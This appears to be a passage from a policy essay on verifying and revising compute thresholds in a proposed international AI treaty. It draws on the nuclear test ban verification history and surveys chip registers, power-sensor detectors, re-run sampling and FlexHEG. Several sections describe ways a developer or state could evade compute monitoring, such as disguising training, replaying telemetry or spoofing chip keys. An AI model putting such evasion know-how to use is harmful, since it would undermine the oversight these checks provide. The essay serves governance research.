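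> 2. The total counts every integer or floating-point operation equally. It includes all training of the model, including repeated steps, and all generation and scoring of data **for that training**, whether or not the developer keeps or publishes the data. It also includes the totals of any models whose parameters the developer copies or merges, counting shared training once.
> 3. The limit is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that **learns from** the output of a model whose total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.
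> 4. A developer whose reserved chips could exceed the limit at the speeds listed in the Annex must obtain consent before training starts, unless it **shows** that it will stay below the limit.
> 5. Consent covers training up to the total stated in the application. Anyone who trains the model further needs new consent before the added training totals 10²⁴ FLOP.

The phrase "for that training" is hard to apply when a company generates data for research and later trains a model on some of it. Inspectors could check when the work was done and who ordered it, but a researcher may not have known then how the data would be used. Counting the compute used to generate every dataset the developer trained on, including any data discarded in the process, would settle most cases.

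"Learns from" is the vaguest phrase. Almost any text collected from the internet now includes some writing by large models, and the developer often can't tell which parts. The drafters could limit the phrase to output that the developer requested from the larger model or bought from someone who had requested it. Payment records would then help check this, although a contractor might not admit where its data came from.

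The word "shows" leaves the Agency to decide how much proof is enough. Heron's records might put its past utilisation at 38 to 42 per cent, but its new cluster uses a faster network, so its utilisation there could differ. The Agency could require a short test on the new chips and add a fixed margin to the result. Heron and the Agency would then only have to settle whether the test resembled the planned run.

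## Can an outside party check the count?

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. The limit, set in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974), was as precise as a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Americans argued for most of the next sixteen years about whether the Soviet Union was keeping to it. At first, the treaty left each country to check the other with its own instruments, which for the United States mainly meant seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

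### A precise limit and an imprecise instrument

Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield by averaging the size of the waves that stations around the world record, then converting this magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a bomb's energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. American officials had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the Nevada formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

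From 1976 the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit. Its scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the geology.

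The US Congress had its research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, study the dispute. Its report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. So did about as many American tests when seismologists estimated their yields the same way. This is what one would expect if both countries were obeying the treaty, because random error puts about half the estimates for a 150-kiloton test above 150. Van der Vink directed the study, so it doesn't independently confirm his later article, but it also cites statistical work at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that reached the same conclusion.

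Officials also misunderstood the uncertainty in the estimates. Seismologists put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a 300-kiloton test could therefore produce a reading of 150. That would happen less than once in 40 tests, and a country that cheated couldn't choose which tests would read low. Under the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of reading 150 or less, so the chance that five such tests would all look legal is less than one in 2,000.

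Van der Vink and Paine think that opponents of a complete test ban deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported the ban, but a former Defense Department official said much the same after leaving office. Better seismology alone might not have settled the dispute, because some of those involved didn't want it settled.

### Measuring before the limit

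The protocol that brought the treaty into force in December 1990 let each country measure the other's tests at close range. Its triggers depended on the yield that the testing country planned:

- Above 35 kilotons, the other country could inspect the test site and check the data it had received about the rock.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could take readings at designated seismic stations. It could also lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time the shock wave as it crushed the cable, although it then gave up the separate site inspection.

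The testing country had to give at least 200 days' notice, and the other country had 20 days to choose its verification methods. If the testing country raised a planned yield from below 50 kilotons to above it, the other country could choose again, and if it chose to measure the yield, the test had to wait another 180 days. For the first five years, a country that planned fewer than two tests a year above 50 kilotons had to accept close measurement by cable of its two largest tests, so it couldn't avoid such measurement by declaring every test small.

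These triggers are set at roughly a quarter and a third of the treaty's limit. A country that planned an illegal 160-kiloton test and wanted to avoid close measurement would have had to declare less than a third of the true yield, a gap that could probably be detected even with distant seismometers. An AI treaty that requires consent above 10²⁶ FLOP could do the same by starting inspections at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that inspectors would already be on site if a run grew larger than planned.

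Close measurement has errors too. The American cable method had an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, and a one-metre mistake in the cable's position could change the estimate by 50 kilotons. In 1988 American scientists demonstrated the method to Soviet colleagues at a test in Nevada. It reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismometers gave 140, which was within the limit. The State Department declared the test lawful, and no crisis followed. The treaty's negotiators had also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

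### Three things to verify

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* reports that explosions at 150 kilotons were easy to detect and to recognise as nuclear, and that only their yield was "remarkably contentious". A training run is harder to detect because it produces no seismic signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on the work that developers declare from checks for work that they don't. Tarn, the imaginary developer with a planned run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its government would have to convince a rival that the declared run is the size Tarn says it is, that Tarn's declared chips did nothing else that needed consent, and that the country has no undeclared chips that could do the same work.

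No single method covers all three.

| Method | What it can prove | What it may expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip register** | How many declared chips exist and where, and so the most they could compute | The size and location of data centres | Inspectors could begin now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| **Activity logs** | Nothing alone, but they commit the developer to an account that others can test | The timing and size of every job | Usable now as a declaration |
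| **Re-running samples** | That the declared work gives the declared result | Code, data and parameters | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| **Power sensors** | Whether a chip is updating a model | Patterns of use, and perhaps a model's design | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| **Network taps** | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared job | Potentially everything the chips exchange | Design stage |
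| **Network speed limits** | That a group of chips can't take an efficient part in a larger run | Very little | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| **On-chip mechanisms** | Which code ran, and on what | Little if they are secure | Parts exist, but not secure against a determined state |
| **Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers** | Physical facts, and secrets that staff are willing to reveal | Whatever people see or know | Usable now |

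### Counting chips and hours

To make a register, inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where each chip was. But each chip would have to identify itself with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

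A register shows only what the chips could do, so the developer would have to account for every hour of every chip to show what they did. Suppose Tarn has 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, its training run needs about 77.2 million chip-hours. Tarn's logs show another 5 million spent answering customers, which leaves 4.2 million. In that time the chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if the logs are accurate, Tarn can't have hidden a second frontier run on these chips.

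Tarn could still have hidden a smaller training run. The model clause in the previous section requires new consent before further training reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, and Tarn's spare chip-hours could supply fifteen times that amount. To rule out such a run from chip-hours alone, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the site's capacity. Broken machines and idle chips would probably take up the remaining 0.3 per cent even if nobody cheated. Inspectors can therefore check the main threshold from chip-hours far more easily than the small allowance for updates.

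Chip-hours also leave the speed of the chips uncertain, and Tarn's total is so close to 10²⁶ FLOP that the assumed speed determines whether the run needed consent. Like the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan, a wrong speed would distort every reading in the same direction, so taking more readings wouldn't help. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how fast a given job should run on a given cluster is an open research problem.

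### Re-running a sample

Reviewers could avoid relying on Tarn's speed figure by repeating part of the training. Tarn would save the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data for each segment of training. The reviewers would pick segments at random, run them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare each result with the copy Tarn saved at the end of that segment. They could also count the operations in each segment themselves.

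Suppose Tarn divides its run into 10,000 segments and the reviewers repeat 60. If 1 segment in 20 has a false record, the reviewers have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only 1 in 200 does, they will miss every false record about three times out of four. Repeating the 60 segments would take 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 19 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

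The reviewers' computer would have to hold Tarn's most valuable secrets, and a Chinese reviewer and an American developer would both have to believe that nobody could copy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a site "a tall order". Technical gaps also remain. Rounding can make two honest runs of the same program differ slightly, so reviewers need a rule for how large a difference to accept. They also need tests for code written to deceive them, which Baker and colleagues count among the unsolved problems. Even a perfect match would confirm only the segments Tarn declared and would reveal nothing about the spare hours.

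### Reading a chip's power

Power measurements are meant to show whether chips were training a model during those spare hours. A chip briefly draws less power when it updates a model's parameters, because it is mostly moving data around in memory. A chip that is only running a model to answer questions never makes these updates. Three groups tested detectors for such power patterns in 2026.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for training using figures that the chip itself reports, such as power and temperature. Their test set included 59 training jobs disguised as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, object that the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could replay a recording of an innocent job. They clamped a probe around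 the power cable instead. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used an outside probe, but trained the detector only on permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | Nine types of chip | One H200, a newer NVIDIA chip | One H200 |
| **Test material** | 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 others | 1,610 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs | 23.4 hours of recordings, with one small model |
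| **Main result** | 98 per cent accuracy | 97 per cent accuracy on models new to the detector | Flagged at least 99.9 per cent of periods with prohibited training |
| **Hardest disguise** | Caught 43 per cent | Caught 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 with an extra test | Caught all five disguises, but no operator adapted to the detector |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even someone who cheated successfully would need more chips or more time. That is encouraging, although a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept that.

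Kimpson also ran his detector continuously through a day of recordings. It caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour, though a rate based on a single false alarm is highly uncertain. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing their behaviour together, as would happen in a large training run. Nobody has yet shown how well that works in a real data centre.

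His detector has a worse weakness because inspectors first have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the recording leaves something out, the detector will usually give constant alarms, and the inspectors will notice. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the detector with known training, but this exposes only some of these failures. It would be better for them to control the chips themselves during the recording.

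Metering a whole building would require far fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that tracks the regular rhythm of a large training run in a data centre's total power use. The paper used simulated power traces, so its results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site, with its cooling, failures and many smaller jobs.

None of these detectors counts FLOP. They also work poorly for reinforcement learning, because a chip generating text for a model to learn from looks like one serving customers, even though the model clause counts generating that text as training. A sensor could therefore correctly report that a chip was doing inference when the chip was contributing to a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects the line between training and inference to become even less reliable as the two grow more alike.

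### Networks, chips and people

Chips training a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while sending text to customers takes very little. Inspectors could use this difference to check for large training runs without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but an outside connection too slow for training. Each group could serve customers but couldn't usefully join other groups in a large run. This limit would be little use for checking Tarn's declared run, which needs fast links between groups, but it would suit the rest of Tarn's chips. Developers might still find ways to train with less communication.

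A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job. Because it could reveal far more than a power sensor, both governments would want to examine every part of it. Baker and colleagues say taps could be added to existing chips, though the strongest versions need redesigned equipment around them.

The chip itself could provide the most detailed record. Some AI chips already have features that check their software at start-up or protect a job from the owner of the machine. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the developer declared. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that FlexHEG could verify how much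 reinforcement learning a developer did. If it verified nearly all the significant work in a data centre, it could also support the claim that nothing forbidden had happened there.

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the wider design at an early stage. A treaty that depended on it now would have no means of verification. A government may also suspect that its rival's chip manufacturer has left a backdoor.

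Inspectors and whistleblowers can do some of the checking sooner. Inspectors can count, photograph and ask questions, and an engineer who knows about a secret run can report it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple to set up, but can't say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer at a private company may talk to an international agency, but one at a military laboratory would risk prison or worse by doing so.

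If the instruments prove inadequate, inspectors can also have the power cut to chips whose use nobody can explain, and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes known chips controllable even when other methods leave doubts. Settling a dispute over Tarn's spare hours this way would be very expensive, but the possibility would give Tarn a strong reason to keep better logs.

### Chips nobody declared

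Tarn's neighbour might have a second data centre that no inspector has visited. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling known chips, keeping track of new ones and finding hidden ones, and conclude that as the compute threshold falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Inspectors can monitor a known chip at any threshold, but a lower threshold means that a smaller site could host a run that exceeds it, and small sites are hard to tell apart from other buildings.

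Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can identify AI data centres reliably above roughly 10 megawatts, but much less reliably below that. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. It might occupy only 2,000 square metres, yet it needs a row of cooling towers that one would expect beside a much larger building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container.

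The estimate depends on one open-source study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better, but nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be hard to hide.

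An analyst could find a large load in electricity records but would need some other reason to think it was AI. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day, and the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though that estimate probably misses some.

Investigators can also start from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten take their ownership figures from *AI Chip Owners*, a database by the research group Epoch AI. The database traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and would leave around a million unaccounted for. Public sources wouldn't show who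 has those chips, but most are probably in ordinary use.

A secret run could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under ten months with 1 per cent of a million missing chips, if those chips were as fast as H100s, sat in one place and ran at 40 per cent of full speed. A site that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Today's methods therefore give a rival government fair but incomplete assurance for a threshold of 10²⁶. They give much less for MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴, because far smaller sites could reach it. The assurance will also weaken as chips improve, because satellites detect sites by their heat, and a 10-megawatt building will hold more computing power every few years.

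A government could also divide a secret run between several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this will become easier, so it recommends tracking chips more than buildings. This is practical for new chips because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Existing chips are harder to track because a government could leave some off its first declaration.

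### Before the run and during it

Before Tarn starts, inspectors can compare its schedule with its chips, code and network, and seal a copy of the code so that any later change to it leaves evidence. They can't verify the final total in advance, because it depends on when Tarn stops. The same code on the same chips gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Tarn stops in week nine and 1.1 × 10²⁶ if it stops in week eleven. If a treaty's checks ended on the day of consent, it would have to rely on Tarn's promise to stop on schedule.

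The 1990 protocol dealt with planned yields by putting a cable beside the bomb. An AI agency has an easier job in one respect. Unlike an explosion, a training run lasts for months, so somebody can stop it if its total compute approaches the approved ceiling. An AI treaty therefore wouldn't need the allowance for accidental breaches that bomb designers got.

An outside party would need an agreed way to read the instruments. The 1974 negotiators planned for this by requiring each country to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, so that the other could correct its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the United States put off, and it didn't take place until June 1988, seven years after the accusations began. The short test that Heron might run on its new chips would serve the same purpose for an AI treaty, if inspectors watched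 it and recorded the chip-hours and power it used. Both sides would then have a shared measurement to start from in any later dispute about speed.

More than one method would help as well. If several independent methods each have the same uncertainty factor K, seismologists calculate the combined factor F as

F = K^(1/√Z)

where Z is the number of methods. Two methods that are each good to a factor of 1.3 give about 1.2 together. This works only for random errors, and only if the methods don't share a source. An estimate from chip-hours and one from Tarn's own logs would both be wrong if Tarn had misreported its speed, so the second method should be something like the re-run samples.

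Suppose Tarn has consent for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the inspectors' combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.2. When their estimate reaches 10²⁶, the true total could already be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The treaty could require Tarn to stop there, or let it continue until the best estimate reaches the approved limit and accept that it may have gone over. Making Tarn stop early seems better because it gives Tarn a reason to install good meters and keep full records, since every improvement in the estimate lets it train longer.

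## How can the threshold be changed without restoring open discretion?

A compute threshold weakens over time, even if inspectors measure every run perfectly, because algorithmic progress (better designs, training methods and data) keeps reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Under a fixed limit, legal models would become steadily more capable. But officials who could change the limit at will could block or allow particular runs.

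### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run at a limit of L FLOP can achieve what once took L × rᵗ. To hold the permitted ability constant, the limit would have to fall to L ÷ rᵗ. The table applies this formula to MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, using four published estimates of r and a period of two years.

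| Yearly fall in compute needed | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP now does what once took | Limit that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| **6 times** | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| **16 times** | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| **60 times** | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that a year or two will pass before the agreement takes effect. Much of this loosening could therefore happen before the limit applied to anyone.

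### What the estimates measure

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest figure. It compares how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection. It then fits a formula in which a model's error falls as its parameters and training data grow, and each year of progress has the same effect as having more of both. The figure covers pre-training only.

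Ho and colleagues' best estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If compute halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, so 8.4 months gives a factor of 2.7, which people usually round to 3. The interval runs from a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 over one year, or about 3 to 40 over two. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of their formula that fitted best, the interval for the yearly factor widened to between 1.6 and 256.

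The estimate of about 6 times comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It uses scores on 38 tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. No model has taken all the tests, so the study puts 179 models and the tests on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability on that test, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The scores belong to finished models, so they include gains from post-training. Six times a year is also just inside the 2024 interval, so the two studies don't really conflict.

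The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold drop in compute per year, and an average using the author's own weights was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold drop for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

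This is catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later models reach a level that an earlier model has already reached. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the result was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data. Catch-up progress is still a sensible measure for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since legal models would be following larger ones that already exist. It is a poorer guide to how soon a legal model could overtake all existing models, which is what MIRI most wants to prevent. Progress would also be slower than any of these estimates if MIRI's restrictions on research worked.

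### Why a formula is hard to write

A treaty could state that the limit falls to a third of its value every January. This rule would be easy to check, but the negotiators would have to pick the rate. If they chose a factor of 3 a year and the compute needed to train an equally capable model actually fell by a factor of 16, then after two years the limit would permit models that once took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 28 times what they intended. If they chose 60 and the true factor was 3, the limit after two years would be 400 times too strict and would ban much harmless work.

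*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates at the low end, from different sources, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But even a correct average may be a bad basis for a schedule, because progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the move to the transformer. Long periods of minor refinement separated such changes. A smooth schedule would be too strict in those periods and much too loose after the next big invention.

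The rate also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the total gain could be as small as 20-fold for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. But extending the 2024 trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. A rate that suits a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore be wrong for an approval trigger at 10²² or 10²⁶.

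Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the test used. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that one well-known estimate for image recognition could change about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult performance level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of the gain may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it. A developer with unusually good private data might then be well ahead of any published average.

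The Agency could instead measure progress each year and adjust the limit accordingly. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical staff test models that were trained legally, to help decide whether to revise the thresholds. Suppose the least compute needed to reach a reference score was 8 × 10²³ FLOP last year, and a new model reaches it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Agency would divide the limit by four, and an outsider with the scores and compute records could repeat the calculation.

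But one unusual model could then move the threshold for everybody. A large company might even lower it on purpose by tuning a small model to the reference tests. If the company's own runs already need approval, it loses little from a lower threshold and may welcome smaller rivals needing approval too. Using several secret tests and capping how much the threshold can change each year would make this harder, but keeping the tests secret would prevent outsiders from repeating the calculation.

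A formula for changing the limit also depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want to stop all progress beyond today's best models, which would mean cutting the limit as fast as algorithms improve. MIRI's own goal is to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is some way beyond today's models, so legal models could improve somewhat before the limit had to fall. Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress can't determine how much they could safely improve, which is a matter of judgment.

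The limit also cannot keep falling indefinitely. The cap on unmonitored chips has to fall with it, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, MIRI's cap of sixteen H100s would drop below two within two years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail long before that. Below some level, lowering the limit further would mostly constrain governments that would have complied anyway.

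### Ways to revise the number

| Procedure | Who decides | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty amendment** | Member governments, usually with ratification at home | Often years | The limit loosens while they negotiate |
| **Scheduled formula** | The original negotiators | None | They may choose the wrong rate |
| **Expert recommendation and vote** | A large majority of members | About a year | Powerful countries may refuse to be outvoted |
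| **Delegated power** | An executive body, unless legislators object | Several months | A vague purpose leaves it wide discretion |
| **Emergency change** | One official, for a short period | None | The official can aim it at a particular run |

Governments rarely amend arms treaties, and MIRI's paper points out that they have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. MIRI would make amendment easier by requiring only the agreement of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Other members could suggest changes, but the Council could ignore them. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years. Over three years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 216-fold if it fell by a factor of 6, so the conference could not be the main way to keep the threshold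 current.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a quicker procedure for changing numerical limits. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. A proposal to tighten the limits on a listed chemical must reach members six months before they meet. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that opposed it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

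Members used this procedure in 1990 to replace a planned halving of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, with a complete phase-out by 2000. They used it again in 1992 to bring the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. An AI treaty could likewise let members change the compute threshold by vote but require an amendment to add new kinds of duty, such as limits on inference.

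But the ozone panels had better evidence than an AI panel would. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. For AI, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts, describes it as still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. A year is also a long wait if AI progress is rapid, and it's hard to imagine the United States or China letting other countries outvote them.

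Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary, so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's delegated power to amend the threshold.

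This procedure is fast and has real checks, but its purpose could justify moving the threshold in either direction. Algorithmic progress now lets smaller runs reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower it. The largest runs also keep growing, so there is a case for raising it if the law should cover only the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues wanted to raise it to 10²⁶ largely for that reason. A treaty that delegates this power should specify whether the threshold tracks a fixed level of ability or a fixed number of developers. Otherwise, an AI agency in the Commission's role could plausibly justify almost any number.

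### Thirty days at the director-general's word

MIRI's paper lets the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if inaction "poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it at that point. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, so presumably either could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up.

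An emergency power of this kind seems necessary. If someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold, a six-month notice period gives every developer six months to use it. But the clause also lets the director-general raise the thresholds, or issue a second emergency order on the same evidence after the first one lapses.

Lowering the threshold could also stop a lawful run halfway. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, has both inspectors' written approval for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. In the run's third week, the director-general lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The article on training requires governments to halt any run they discover above the thresholds, with no exception for runs already approved. Tarn has to stop, and may start again only when China vetoes the change thirty days later.

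The drafters could allow the emergency power only to lower the threshold, require new evidence for a second order, and let approved runs continue unless the order explains why the new danger applies to them. Tarn would still face some risk, but it would know what the director-general had to show.

MIRI argues that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. Consensus does make the number harder to raise, but a deadlock also prevents anyone from lowering it, and algorithmic progress then weakens the limit without a vote. A schedule of modest automatic cuts could reverse this default. For example, a trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP could halve every January unless the United States and China both agreed to skip a year. Halving would probably be too slow, since it is near the bottom of the 2024 interval for algorithmic progress. If efficiency actually tripled each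 year, the trigger after two years would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to match a run that once took 2.25 × 10²⁶. But neither government could keep the old number by itself, and members could vote for larger cuts if the evidence supported them.

### Does the discretion just move to the rule-maker?

A sceptic can object that none of these procedures removes discretion. The trigger was supposed to stop officials from choosing whose run needs consent, but whoever sets the number can still make that choice by moving it. Suppose Heron, the other imaginary developer, plans a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and all other planned runs are either below 4 × 10²⁵ or above 10²⁶. Cutting the trigger from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ would impose a new consent requirement on Heron alone, even though the rule would not name Heron.

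The usual reply is that a general change, announced in advance, is harder to use against one company. If a cut to the threshold takes effect in six months, Heron may be able to start its run before then or make it smaller. The cut would also apply to later runs by companies in the countries that voted for it, whereas a refusal addressed to Heron would not restrict those companies. And everyone can see that the threshold has changed and ask why, while a reviewer's bias in one case may be impossible to prove.

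This reply would be stronger if there were thousands of developers, but frontier AI has so few that officials may know each one's plans, especially if the treaty makes developers declare them months ahead. The staff who recommend a threshold will often also read the applications, because the models they test provide the best evidence of how fast algorithms are improving. Exceptions make it even easier to aim a threshold at particular developers, since a government could agree to a lower threshold and then obtain an exemption for its own company's "medical" model.

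A treaty can make all this harder, though some judgment would remain. It could forbid any single vote from cutting the threshold by more than a factor of three. Except in an emergency, it could also exempt from a cut any runs that developers had declared before the cut was proposed. The staff could publish the test results behind each recommendation, with the developers' names removed. The treaty could bar members from granting new exemptions in the same year as a cut. Heron's run would then go ahead under the old threshold, and a rival that wanted to stop it would have to claim an emergency and provide evidence of one.

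A schedule set in advance is the hardest kind of threshold change to use against a particular country's companies. If negotiators agree in 2026 to halve the threshold in 2029, neither Washington nor Beijing can know whose training runs will be near it by then, or whether the change will hurt its own companies or the other's. The negotiators still have to use judgment to choose the rate, and they may well get it wrong.
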